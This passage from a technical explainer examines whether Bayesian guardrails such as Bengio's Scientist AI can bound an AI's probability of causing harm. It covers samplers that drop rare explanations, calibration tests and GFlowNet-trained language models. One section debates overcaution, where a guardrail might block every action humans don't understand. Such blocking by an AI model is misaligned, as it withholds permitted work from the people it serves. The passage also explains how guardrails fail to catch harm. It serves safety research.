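At ρ = 2%, the true risk is too small to count, and at ρ = 0.05%, the report of 0.043% is not low enough to count as confident. An understatement is a failure at some ρ whenever the exact probability is more than twice the reported one. The definition, applied at every ρ, therefore covers the large relative errors that the missing-mass bound does not rule out.

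The guarantee is weaker than the definition because it assumes convergence, meaning that the Predictor's absolute error falls below a shrinking bound δ on all but a vanishing share of queries. Every failure at level ρ involves an error of more than ρ/2, so once δ is below ρ/2, failures can occur only within that vanishing share. The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, which is harder to meet when ρ is small. Ruling out the crack error at ρ = 0.9% requires an absolute error below 0.45 percentage points, and doing the same for a one-in-a-million risk requires an error below half a millionth. A sampler that has stopped producing an explanation gets no correction from its own draws, so it may never become that accurate.

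Bengio and colleagues accept that rare queries remain an open problem. They compare overconfidence on such queries with established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach untested conditions. If one query in a million concerns a plant that may have a crack, getting every such query wrong adds only one in a million to a Predictor's failure rate. Averaging over all queries seems wrong for safety, because the rare queries may be the ones somebody installed the guardrail for. Nobody can yet calculate ε for a particular network, either.

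### Margins and abstention

Bengio and colleagues rely on safety margins and abstention for networks with finite training. Adding a margin δ to every risk estimate has the same effect as lowering the guardrail's limit by δ.

The margin δ is hard to choose. With a limit of 0.1% and a margin of 0.05 points, the plant's report has to be below 0.05%, so the faulty report of 0.043% passes. Covering the actual error would take a margin of 0.90 points, which is nine times the limit, so the guardrail would withhold everything.

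Under the missing-mass bound, a developer who knew that the missing mass was below 0.05%, and that the system had the right accident probabilities, could safely use a margin δ of 0.05 percentage points. To certify that a risk is below one in a million, the developer would need to show that the missing mass is also below one in a million, which requires knowing about explanations that the network doesn't produce.

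Abstention has a similar weakness because it needs some sign of uncertainty, and a network that has lost the crack explanation gives about the same low figure on every run. A stricter log-odds threshold doesn't help in the inspection example either. The estimated difference there is zero, so the threshold would have to drop to zero to catch it, and the guardrail would then withhold every answer that didn't lower the estimated risk.

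### Using the most cautious plausible theory

Another approach, proposed by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, is to act on the worst plausible explanation instead of the average. When several theories fit the data equally well and one is right, but nobody knows which, most of them may be wrong about a danger. The highest estimate of the danger, however, is never lower than the right theory's estimate. The remaining problem is deciding which theories to include.

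Their rule ranks the theories from most to least probable. It admits a theory i if

P(i | D) ≥ α × Σ P(j | D)

where the sum covers theory i and all the theories ranked above it, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. In the plant, the glitch's posterior is all of its sum, the worn part's is 17% of its sum and the crack's is 1.8%. At α = 0.1 the set contains the glitch and the worn part, and the highest accident probability in it is 0.2%. At α = 0.01 the crack joins them and the figure jumps to 50%.

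By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is a chance of failure, not the margin above. While the true theory is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true theory's estimate. The data don't have to be independent draws from a fixed source, so the result also covers an agent whose actions affect what it observes.

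The proof uses 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. When the true theory generates the data, this quantity does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a stock ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ, since otherwise buying it and waiting would be profitable. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. This lower bound is above α, and the sum in the rule is never more than one, so the rule keeps the true theory.

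If the crack is the true explanation, its prior is 0.005, and 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00025. The crack's posterior of 0.018 is well above that. But developers don't know which theory is true, so they don't know its prior either. Under the prior that favours short theories, a true theory of 100 bits has a prior probability of about 10^−30, so α would have to be below 10^−31. The maximum number of theories in the set grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, so a strict guarantee may require consulting a very large number of theories.

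For independent draws from a fixed source, the paper has a simpler rule that doesn't need α. The rule picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability. In the plant example, that theory is the crack, so the rule gives 50%. The guarantee applies only once there is enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much.

### The exploding bandit

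Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Each of the ten options had ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determined which features paid, and every reward included random noise. The agent started by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updated by Bayes' rule after each reward. An episode lasted up to 25 steps but ended early if a reward exceeded a set level, which made the bandit explode.

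Each guardrail blocked options whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a limit. One estimated that chance by averaging over all theories, as a belief report does. Another used the true list, which no real system would have, and the other two used the rules above. Over 10,000 episodes per setting, the averaging guardrail had no explosions at strict limits but frequent ones at looser limits, where it also generally earned less than the guardrail that used the true list.

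The results for the plausible set depended strongly on α. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were common. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The simpler rule was about as restrictive as the plausible set with a low α, although the data did not meet the rule's conditions.

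A separate test measured how often the highest estimate in the set was above the true chance of an explosion. Each list had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 90% at α = 0.0001 but gives no guarantee at α = 0.001. For larger values of α, the actual rate was well above the guaranteed one. This high overall rate came from the less dangerous options, however. When Bengio and colleagues looked only at options with a true explosion chance of 50%, a large α usually gave estimates that were too low.

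These experiments show the downside of caution under ideal conditions. Bengio explains in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that they are toy settings in which a computer can do the Bayesian calculations exactly. They didn't use a learned sampler, so the results don't show how the rules perform when theories are missing.

### If the search misses a theory

A real guardrail could not list every theory and would have to search for the worst plausible one. It can't find a theory worse than the worst one that exists, so an incomplete search can only lower the estimate. If the search misses the crack, the plant's figure drops from 50% to 0.2%, a factor of 250, whereas the average fell by a factor of 22. The missing-mass bound doesn't apply to a maximum, and losing 1.8% of the posterior here causes an error of 49.8 points.

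Wrong weights distort a maximum less than an average. If a sampler gives the crack a weight of 0.006 instead of 0.018, the average falls to 0.34%, but the maximum stays at 50% as long as the crack remains in the set. Using the maximum reduces the harm from wrong weights but increases the harm from losing an explanation entirely.

The 2024 paper lists the search and the effect of approximation error as open problems, and warns that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. Bengio had proposed one way to search in his February 2024 post, which is to draw explanations as if the harm had already happened. This multiplies each posterior by the chance of an accident, so the crack would make up 96% of the draws instead of 1.8%, and the draws would be unlikely to miss it by chance. But Bengio also notes that one network would supply both sets of probabilities, so an explanation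 missing from the first would be missing from the second.

A missing explanation also removes the basis of the theorem. A sampler that drops the crack and rescales the remaining probabilities has the same posterior as someone who gave cracks a prior of zero, and the theorem requires a positive prior for the truth. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note on the paper, argues that the theorem then doesn't guarantee even an approximate bound. It adds that confirming the condition would require checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide.

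Bengio and colleagues point out that, for independent data, the posterior still settles on the theories closest to the truth when the truth itself is absent. This partly answers the note's criticism, but closeness here means predicting the data well overall. A theory that leaves out cracks may predict nearly every instrument reading and still be badly wrong about accidents, so the criticism seems right where harm is concerned.

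### Would unlikely theories paralyse the system?

Bengio's 2024 post proposed rejecting an action if any plausible hypothesis predicted major harm. In an online discussion of the post, a critic objected that a system that paused for every improbable hypothesis would never do anything. The critic also discussed the hypothesis that harm follows whenever humans would not understand what is going on. The critic thought this hypothesis would not be especially improbable and would block most of the novel actions people might want an advanced AI to take.

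Suppose this alarm hypothesis has a posterior of 0.1% and predicts that every action humans don't understand is certain to cause harm. With α at 0.00025, the hypothesis belongs to the plausible set, so the estimated risk of each of those actions is 100%. Under averaging, the hypothesis adds only about 0.1 percentage points to each estimate, so a limit of 0.5% would let otherwise safe actions through and still stop the plant. But if the hypothesis had a posterior of 1%, any limit low enough to stop the plant at 0.94% would also stop every action that humans don't understand.

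A defender of the proposal replied that a good posterior would let developers choose how probable a hypothesis must be before the system acts on it, and vary that threshold by context. The critic answered that developers can already adjust the threshold of an ordinary classifier, and that training several networks from different random starting points is roughly equivalent to drawing several hypotheses from the posterior. The critic argued that, with N networks, a fuller Bayesian calculation would add something only for risks with a probability below about 1/N, where alarm hypotheses would cause trouble anyway.

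The plant's risk lies in that range. Four independent draws from its posterior would miss the crack 93% of the time, so a small group of networks cannot replace the calculation here. Whether the full posterior would be more useful depends on how probable the alarm hypotheses are compared with the real dangers, and neither side gives figures for this.

Evidence would rule out some alarm hypotheses. One harmless case refutes a theory that predicts certain and immediate harm, but not one that predicts harm years later. Bengio and colleagues concede that some simple theories might fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent, but they leave open how much overcaution would limit what the agent can do.

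Others in the discussion disagreed about how much paralysis matters. One pointed out that doing nothing can also cause harm. Another answered that an AI too cautious to take charge of a burning aircraft could still do valuable research, including designing safer successors. That person worried more about a system that found no action safe enough, because its programmers would probably keep relaxing the threshold until it did something useful.

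Lost explanations make that temptation worse. A sampler that drops unlikely explanations drops false alarms along with real dangers, so its guardrail blocks fewer actions and looks more useful. Developers who compare guardrails by how much work they allow could choose the one whose sampler dropped the explanation involving the crack.

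## How are learned posteriors tested for calibration, and what have the tests found?

Testers usually check a learned posterior on simulated cases, where they know the true explanation because they sampled it themselves. In a large study of this kind, every method was overconfident on at least one problem. The tests are good at detecting a posterior that is much too narrow or leans to one side. They may need thousands of cases to detect that a posterior has lost an explanation as rare as the crack, and some versions never detect it.

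### Ranking the truth among the sampler's draws

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced a widely used test. It requires a prior and a simulator, a program that generates data from a given explanation. The tester takes these steps:

1. Draw a "true" explanation from the prior.
2. Simulate data from that explanation.
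3. Give the data to the learned sampler and draw, say, 99 explanations.
4. Assign each explanation a number, such as the chance of an accident under it, and count how many of the 99 draws have a lower number than the truth. This count is the truth's rank.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the sampler is exact, the truth and the 99 draws all come from the same posterior, so the truth is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions and the histogram is flat. A U shape means the posterior is too narrow, because the truth too often lies outside the range of the draws. A hump in the middle means it is too wide, and a slope means the draws are systematically too high or too low.

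In the plant example, most of the 99 draws would be sensor glitches, which all have the same accident risk, so they would tie. Modrák, Moon and colleagues break such ties at random in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022), so that the test also works for discrete explanations.

Suppose the sampler never draws the crack. In the 0.5% of simulated cases where the crack is the truth, every draw has a lower accident risk, so the truth always takes the top position. In the other cases, the truth is equally likely to take any position, because the sampler still draws glitches and worn parts in the right proportions. The truth therefore takes the top position in about 1.5% of all cases instead of 1%.

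After 600 simulations, that means about nine truths instead of six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Talts and colleagues draw a band around the flat histogram that should contain 99% of the chance variation, and the expected excess reaches the edge of this band only after about 2,700 simulations. When simulations are scarce, they suggest merging neighbouring positions into wider bars, but this makes the excess harder to detect, because a bar of ten positions would hold 10.45% of the truths instead of 10%.

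### How many cases it takes

If 0.5% of simulated cases have a crack, the chance that n cases include none is 0.995^n, so it takes about 600 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A crack produces the odd reading only 40% of the time, so it takes about 1,500 cases to have a 95% chance of including a crack with that reading.

One such case proves little, since 100 draws from an exact sampler would also miss the crack 16% of the time. A sampler that gives cracks a third of their proper probability is also hard to detect. Over 600 cases, its probabilities imply one crack, while three occur on average. But if its probabilities were correct, three or more cracks would still occur 8% of the time by chance. Over 6,000 cases, its probabilities imply 10 cracks while 30 occur on average, a conclusive difference.

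A tester who already suspects that a sampler misses cracks can run simulations in which every case has a crack. A thousand such cases would produce about 400 odd readings. With 20 draws for each odd reading, an exact sampler would produce about 144 cracks among the 8,000 draws, and a sampler that misses cracks entirely would produce none. This method only works for explanations that somebody thought to test. Finding other missed explanations requires tests that don't depend on a known truth.

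### Why a sampler that ignores the data can pass

A sampler that always draws from the prior passes the rank test in its original form, because the simulated true values come from the same prior and their ranks are therefore uniform. In the plant, such a sampler would report the accident risk of 0.28% that follows from the priors alone, whatever the instrument showed.

Modrák and colleagues showed that the test can detect this sampler if the ranked number depends on the data as well as the explanation. They usually use the likelihood, which is the probability of the reading given the explanation. An odd reading has a probability of 0.1 under a glitch, 0.2 under a worn part and 0.4 under a crack, and the corresponding probabilities for a normal reading are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Whichever reading occurs, the true explanation tends to give it a higher probability than the sampler's draws do. The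 truth therefore ranks too high for both readings, and the two errors add up instead of cancelling.

Their experiments involved inferring two unknown numbers from a few noisy measurements. When the sampler returned the prior, the ranks of the unknown numbers showed no problem, but the ranks of the likelihood showed large errors after a handful of simulations. Detecting a sampler that ignored one of three measurements took about 20 simulations. When the sampler ignored one of twenty, the joint likelihood of all the measurements showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the ignored measurement alone revealed the problem much sooner, but choosing to test it requires some idea of where the fault is.

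Modrák and colleagues proved that ranking by the true posterior divided by the sampler's posterior can, in principle, expose any error, but people who need the test don't have the true posterior.

### Expected coverage

Testers can also check how often a posterior's credible regions contain the true explanation. A 95% credible region is a set of explanations that together receive 95% of the posterior probability, usually the smallest such set. *Expected coverage* is the share of simulated cases in which the region contains the true explanation. If the 95% regions contain it in only 80% of cases, the sampler is overconfident.

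For the plant, the table compares the exact posterior with the output of a sampler that has dropped the crack as a possible explanation. Every reading is classed as either odd or normal, and the set used is the smallest set of explanations whose combined probability reaches the stated level.

| Credible region | Cases | Coverage, exact posterior | Coverage, crack lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Odd reading | 98.2% | 98.2% |
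| 95% | All readings | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 99% | Odd reading | 100% | 98.2% |
| 99% | All readings | 99.7% | 99.5% |

At the 95% level, both samplers' regions consist of the glitch and the worn part, so the test cannot distinguish them. At the 99% level, the faulty sampler's region contains the true cause too rarely when the reading is odd. But its average coverage over all readings is 99.5%, so it looks slightly too cautious.

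With thousands of explanations instead of three, the loss would lower coverage at every level. If a sampler lost 1.8% of the posterior in every case, its 95% regions would contain the truth 93.3% of the time, and 5,000 cases would be enough to detect the shortfall. But if the loss averages 0.5% over all the data, as it does in the plant, coverage falls to 94.5%, a gap that chance could explain with 5,000 cases.

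One remedy is to test only on data like those observed. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) adapted the rank test to check inference conditional on the observed data, by drawing the simulated truths from the posterior instead of the prior. For the plant, this would raise the share of cracks among the truths from 0.5% to 1.8%, provided the draws come from the correct posterior. If they come from the sampler under test, and that sampler never draws a crack, no crack will appear among the truths.

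### Distances to random points

*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a coverage test called TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points). For each simulated case, the tester picks a random reference point and calculates the fraction of the sampler's draws that lie closer to it than the true value does. If the sampler is exact, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many cases. TARP is therefore a rank test applied to distances from a random point.

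TARP can reveal errors that ordinary coverage tests miss. Lemos and colleagues built a sampler whose bias varied with the true value so that its ordinary coverage looked perfect, and TARP detected the bias. They also reconstructed images of distant galaxies, each with 256 unknown brightness values, from views distorted by a nearer galaxy's gravity. With 500 simulations and 1,000 draws for each, TARP distinguished an exact sampler from a slightly biased one.

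A sampler's posterior is provably exact if its coverage is correct for every way of choosing the reference point from the data. But the proof assumes that the sampler can produce everything the true posterior allows, so it does not apply to a sampler that has lost part of the posterior's support. The choice of reference points also matters in practice. A sampler that returned the prior passed the coverage test when the points did not depend on the data, but failed when they did.

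TARP plots are easy to misread. An overconfident sampler's curve runs above the diagonal at low credibility levels and below it at high ones. The sampler's draws cluster tightly, so the true value is often closer to the reference point than all of them or farther away than all of them. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026), a study of exploding stars, treats any part of the curve below the diagonal as a sign of overconfidence, which is correct for ordinary coverage but not for TARP.

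### The overconfidence study

Scientists often have a simulator for a process but cannot calculate the likelihood of what they observe. In *simulation-based inference*, they use simulated examples to approximate the posterior instead. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) measured the expected coverage of seven such methods on seven problems.

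Two of the methods were amortized. Neural posterior estimation trains a network to output the posterior directly. Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to tell matching pairs of explanation and data from mismatched ones. The classifier's odds estimate the factor by which the data raise or lower an explanation's probability (3.6 for the crack). The other five methods start over for each observation. Two keep the simulations that most resemble the observation, and three train a network in rounds that concentrate on the most promising explanations.

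The problems included an epidemic, a queue, predators and prey, particle collisions, streams of stars and the gravitational waves from colliding black holes. Each had only a few unknown numbers to estimate. Training used between about 1,000 and 131,000 simulations. Hermans and colleagues tested the amortized networks on at least 5,000 new cases and the other methods on 300, because the other methods needed a complete new run for each case. Some combinations required too much computation to test.

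Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations and with the methods that start afresh, but running many simulations did not always prevent it. Neural posterior estimation was sometimes overconfident even though its training minimizes forward KL divergence, which heavily penalizes omissions.

Hermans and colleagues suggest that methods that work in rounds could go wrong if an early round wrongly rules out some explanations. Later rounds would then run few simulations of them, so the network would get little evidence that could correct the error. GFlowNets that train on their own samples have much the same problem.

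Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than using a single network, though coverage was sometimes still too low. If all five posteriors leave out the crack, the average will also leave it out.

The study tested credibility levels from 5% to 95%, so it gives strong evidence that learned posteriors can be too narrow in general, but little evidence about explanations with a probability of 1% or less. If a crack has a prior probability of 0.5%, there is a 22% chance that 300 cases would include no cracks.

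*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024), a thesis that went online in March 2026, restates these results and adds a small example of inferring the strength of gravity and a feather's air resistance from the time the feather takes to fall. Delaunoy trained four kinds of network on the same 10,000 simulations and ran the rank test on 1,000 new ones, ranking the product of the two unknowns. The test rejected three of the four networks at the 1% level.

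The estimator that passed the rank test used neural ratio estimation. But its average forward KL divergence from the true posterior was about 0.65 nats higher than that of the neural posterior estimator, which the test rejected most strongly. Passing a rank test is weak evidence that a posterior is accurate, because the test can detect a small but consistent error in the quantity it ranks and miss a larger error elsewhere.

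### Training methods that err on the side of caution

Hermans and colleagues call a posterior estimator conservative if its credible regions contain the truth at least as often as their stated probability. They argue that this matters more in science than exactness, because wrongly ruling out a true explanation does more damage than failing to rule out a false one.

Delaunoy developed a training method called balancing, which discourages overconfident answers. In neural ratio estimation, a perfect classifier's average output on matching pairs and its average output on mismatched pairs add up to one, and balancing penalizes a network when its averages don't. In the experiments, balanced networks were often either close to calibrated or underconfident. For simulators too slow to supply many examples, Delaunoy used Bayesian neural networks, which average over many possible parameter settings.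 These also reduced overconfidence.

Leonte, Huser and Veraart (2026) write in *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* that conservative training does not fully fix miscalibration. They also found that ordinary neural ratio estimation can put the peak of the likelihood in the wrong place, so even its best guess is wrong. An alternative that builds coverage into the training loss takes too much computation beyond two or three unknowns. Their method splits the problem into a chain of easier ones, each about a single unknown, and then recalibrates the trained classifiers.

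A more serious problem for belief reports is that a posterior can be cautious about explanations and still understate harm. A network can become less confident by staying closer to the prior. In the plant, that would lower the probability of a crack after the odd reading from 1.8% towards 0.5%, and the reported accident risk from 0.94% towards 0.28%. A guardrail needs estimates that err towards overstating harm, which conservative coverage does not guarantee.

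### How far GFlowNets are from their targets

Researchers have also directly measured how far a GFlowNet's distribution is from its target, usually with total variation distance, which is half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all objects x. This distance equals the missing mass, so it also limits the error of a belief report.

da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, tracked this distance on four standard tasks with several versions of the training loss. During training, it was roughly 0.4 to 0.8 for sequences and for positions on a grid, 0.2 to 0.3 for evolutionary trees, and 0.05 to 0.1 for sets. Even 0.05 is nearly three times the distance of 0.018 that losing the crack would cause. At distances like these, a network could have lost many rare objects or none.

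Some of the error comes from the network's design. *Analyzing GFlowNets* (Silva, 2024), an earlier version of this work, proved that GFlowNets can learn any distribution over trees, given a suitable way of building them, but fail on some simple combinations of graphs and scores. These networks cannot tell certain partly built graphs apart, so they treat them alike even when the target requires different probabilities, and more training does not help. Giving the network information about where each possible step leads removes some of these failures.

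Many developers use easier measures, which can be misleading. One, often called accuracy, divides the average score of the network's draws by the average score of exact draws and caps the result at 1. In the plant example, exact draws have an average score of 0.0763. A sampler that no longer produces the crack averages 0.0776, and one that produces only sensor glitches averages 0.09, so both would have perfect accuracy.

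da Silva and colleagues propose comparing the two distributions within many random subsets of the objects and averaging the differences. This tracked the true distance closely and needed up to a thousand times less computation. It can also magnify a rare omission. If a subset contains only the worn part and the crack, the crack should have 9.5% of the probability there, so its absence is much easier to see than at 1.8%. But the tester needs a way to get the crack into a subset in the first place.

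A low training loss can guarantee that the learned distribution is close to the target, but only under strict conditions. *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar et al., 2026) proves that if the trajectory-balance loss is at most c² on every path, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most 1 − e^(−2c). Guaranteeing a distance below 0.018 would require a loss below about 0.00008 on every path, including those the network never takes.

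Nobody can check every path, so they also give a version for samples. The tester draws m paths from the true target and n from the network. If the loss is at most c² on all of them, then with confidence 1 − 2α the distance is at most

e^(2c) − 1 + ln(1/α)/m + ln(1/α)/n

This formula is attractive for large problems because it does not depend on the number of possible objects. With 95% confidence and a loss of exactly zero, about 410 paths from each source would certify a distance below 0.018, and about 7.4 million from each would certify one below a millionth. But the formula requires m draws from the true target, which the network was supposed to provide.

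A network must generalize well to give sensible probabilities to objects it has never seen. *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) found that the functions these networks learn have a structure that helps them generalize, but that the results are sensitive to training on paths the network did not generate itself. According to *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (2025), generalization gets worse as the number of possible partial and finished objects grows. This matters for explanations in words because the number of possible explanations is enormous.

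Errors can also carry over from one update to the next. Da Silva and colleagues trained GFlowNets on data that arrived in batches, with each network using the previous network's posterior as its prior. Their analysis suggests that a poor earlier posterior matters little if the new batch is large. That cannot hold when the earlier posterior gives a hypothesis zero probability, because Bayes' rule never raises it. If a network gave a crack zero probability after the first reading, a hundred more readings that pointed to a crack would not change that.

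### When real data differ from the simulator

All the tests that use simulated truths assume that the simulator and the prior are correct. If real cracks are ten times as common as the prior assumes, an exact sampler still passes every test while reporting a crack probability of 0.94% instead of 8.1%. Talts and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing the model's predictions with real data. In the plant, the model predicts an odd reading in 11.1% of cases, and the true rate would be 12.4%. Establishing that difference would take nearly 4,000 real readings and would not show that cracks were the cause.

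An amortized network can also be unreliable when real data are unlike anything in its training data. Leonte and colleagues note that a learned ratio is valid only where training examples are plentiful. A new type of sensor might produce readings that the simulator never generates, and a test on simulated readings would not check the network's answers to the new ones.

### Explanations written in language

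The rank test could work for explanations in words, because it needs only a number for each explanation and random tie-breaking. It is harder to build the simulator, which must draw explanations from a stated prior and generate realistic evidence from each. That is feasible for an artificial plant with a fixed list of faults, but no simulator produces the evidence that would follow from an arbitrary scientific theory. TARP also needs a distance between explanations, and its theorem covers only continuous quantities. "The weld has cracked" and "there is a fracture in the joint" should be close together, but "the weld has not cracked" should be far from both, even though it shares most of its words with the first.

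The Predictor in the Scientist AI design outputs probabilities, so testers could also compare these with how real questions turn out, without a simulator. They would still need many cases. For the plant's 0.94% accident probability, they would need about 320 similar readings to have a 95% chance of seeing even one accident.

The finding most likely to carry over to language models is that a training method can be correct in theory and still give overconfident posteriors in practice. Hermans and colleagues expected similar or worse overconfidence with more unknowns, but did not test this. The sizes of the errors probably do not carry over, because the tested networks were small and dealt with a few numbers or simple objects. Language models have far more knowledge to draw on, and researchers have to measure their errors separately.

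## How faithfully do language models sample from a posterior?

Language models can learn to sample from a posterior, but they are often far off when the target is rare. In a November 2026 benchmark that compared samplers with exact draws, no method was faithful while using little compute. The benchmark tested a model's replies to a prompt, not explanations of evidence. Studies of models that sample lines of reasoning mostly report whether the answers became more accurate or more varied. Both can improve even as the sampler drops an explanation like the crack.

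### Reasoning as a hidden explanation

A language model writes text from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can easily sample what might follow a given text but has difficulty sampling what might lead to a given ending. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) treats the harder problem as Bayesian inference. In one of its examples, a story begins with a hungry cat and ends with the cat sleepy and no longer hungry. A middle sentence in which the cat eats a mouse would explain the change.

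Suppose a text has a beginning X, a missing middle Z and an ending Y. The language model supplies every number that Bayes' rule needs. The prior P(Z | X) is the probability that the model writes this middle after this beginning, and the likelihood P(Y | X, Z) is the probability that it then writes this ending. The posterior probability of a middle is proportional to its score, which is the product of the two. The same method works if X is a question, Y its answer and Z a chain of reasoning linking them. The probability of an answer is then an average over all chains of reasoning, just as a belief report is an average over explanations.

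Nobody can compute that average exactly, so Hu and colleagues trained a copy of the language model as a GFlowNet, to write each Z with probability proportional to its score. Their loss is related to trajectory balance but applies to every stretch of the text as well as the whole. They trained on texts sampled from the copy, both at its normal randomness and with the randomness turned up or down, and on stored earlier texts. For a new question, the trained copy writes several chains of reasoning, the original model answers after each one, and the system combines the answers, for example by majority vote.

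The sampling target is the language model's own posterior, including any mistakes in it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, so it does not address miscalibration. In their arithmetic task, the model gave some incorrect reasoning a very high probability, and they had to show it three worked examples whenever it scored a chain of reasoning.

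### Better answers are weak evidence of a better posterior

Hu and colleagues tested sampling against a known target by asking GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, for a random whole number up to 100, with every number equally likely. The KL divergence from the uniform target was 3.37 nats before GFlowNet training and 0.0001 after it. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, taught the model to write valid numbers, but the model still produced some much more often than others, since every valid number earned the same reward. Each number had a target probability of about 1%, somewhat below the crack's 1.8%, so a GFlowNet can preserve options that unlikely, at least when there are only about a hundred and all are equally likely.

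The results reported for the reasoning tasks are accuracy scores. One task was to add and subtract several numbers using a calculator that handles only two numbers at a time. Another was to decide whether a sentence about a film states a fact or an opinion.

| Task | GFlowNet | Fine-tuning on examples | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 3 numbers | 95.2% | 72.1% | 30.6% |
| Arithmetic, 4 numbers | 75.4% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
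| Arithmetic, 5 numbers (longer than in training) | 40.7% | 12.8% | 5.6% |
| Film sentences, 10 labelled examples | 71.4% | 64.3% | – |
| Film sentences, 50 labelled examples | 87.7% | 89.7% | – |

These gains are large where examples are few or problems are long, but they provide little evidence of how well a model samples unlikely explanations. After the plant's odd reading, a system that no longer considered a crack possible would predict "no accident" and be right 99% of the time, as would a system using the exact posterior.

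Their story task most resembles explaining evidence. The model had to supply the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. GPT-4 rated the finished stories for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave the GFlowNet 3.4, fine-tuning 2.7 and the original human sentences 4.3. A coherent sentence is a plausible explanation, but the ratings don't measure whether the sampler produced each explanation in proportion to its posterior probability.

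The arithmetic results also depended on 50 worked solutions that Hu and colleagues put into the store of training texts. Without these solutions, the results were poor. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network could not find good reasoning by itself, and they list exploration as an open problem. Someone training an Explainer to find unknown causes would have no worked solutions for causes nobody has thought of.

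*Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (Sun, Hua and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to questions about images and raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model by 6.6%. When the network explored without restriction, it wrote meaningless text to which it assigned high probability, so the training now discards any chain of reasoning that scores too far below a reference chain from a stronger model. This filter could harm a belief report. In the plant, the crack's score is 45 times lower than the glitch's, so a strict filter with the glitch as its reference would remove the crack before the network could learn from it.

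The other change affects how the system combines answers. Their formula weights each sampled chain by a quantity that includes the chain's probability, even though probable chains are already sampled more often. This counts the posterior twice, which has the same effect as squaring the scores and nearly removes the crack. Double counting may help a system choose the single best answer, which was their aim, but it would give the wrong probability.

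### Keeping several lines of reasoning alive

Reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems usually rewards correct answers, and the model tends to settle on a few ways of reaching them. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to match a target distribution over solutions. Each solution's target probability is proportional to its probability under the original model times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how much the reward counts. Two solutions with the same reward keep their original relative probabilities, so an unusual but correct method should stay unusual without disappearing.

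Training may not reach that target. Zhu and colleagues minimize reverse KL through the trajectory-balance loss because they can draw samples only from the model they are training. As the plant example showed, this loss barely increases when the model leaves out an unlikely possibility. They also divide each solution's log-probability by its length to keep training stable, which changes the target when solutions differ in length.

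FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six sets of maths problems with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same question. The language model GPT-4o-mini rated the diversity of solutions to competition problems, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. In one example, the model trained with GRPO applied the same inequality three times and failed, while the model trained with FlowRL tried assuming symmetry and solved the problem.

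A later experiment makes it doubtful that matching the target explains these gains. Trajectory balance needs Z, the total by which scores are divided to give probabilities. FlowRL trains a small extra network to estimate Z for each problem. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced that estimate with random numbers. Average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 36.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model, but fell from 48.4% to 44.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model. If a model does just as well with a random Z, its accuracy is not evidence that it has learned the right probabilities.

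Liu and colleagues instead estimate Z from the solutions that the model has already written for each problem. Their method, GFlowRL, reached 40.9% with the smaller model. A language model rated its diversity at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.6 for FlowRL and 1.2 for GRPO. They also compared a 14-billion-parameter version with DeepCoder, which others had trained from the same starting point with a variant of GRPO. Each model had 16 attempts at each of 408 programming problems. GFlowRL alone solved 108 of them, and DeepCoder alone solved two. This is good evidence that a larger number of useful approaches survived GFlowRL's training.

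One test of distribution matching used an artificial target with three clusters of points in 100 dimensions. Plots after 500 training steps, a typical length for this kind of language-model training, show that GRPO concentrated on one cluster, while FlowRL spread its samples almost evenly and didn't find the clusters. GFlowRL divided its samples among the clusters better than either. However, none of the clusters is rare, so the test can't show whether a method would miss a rare one, and it doesn't involve language.

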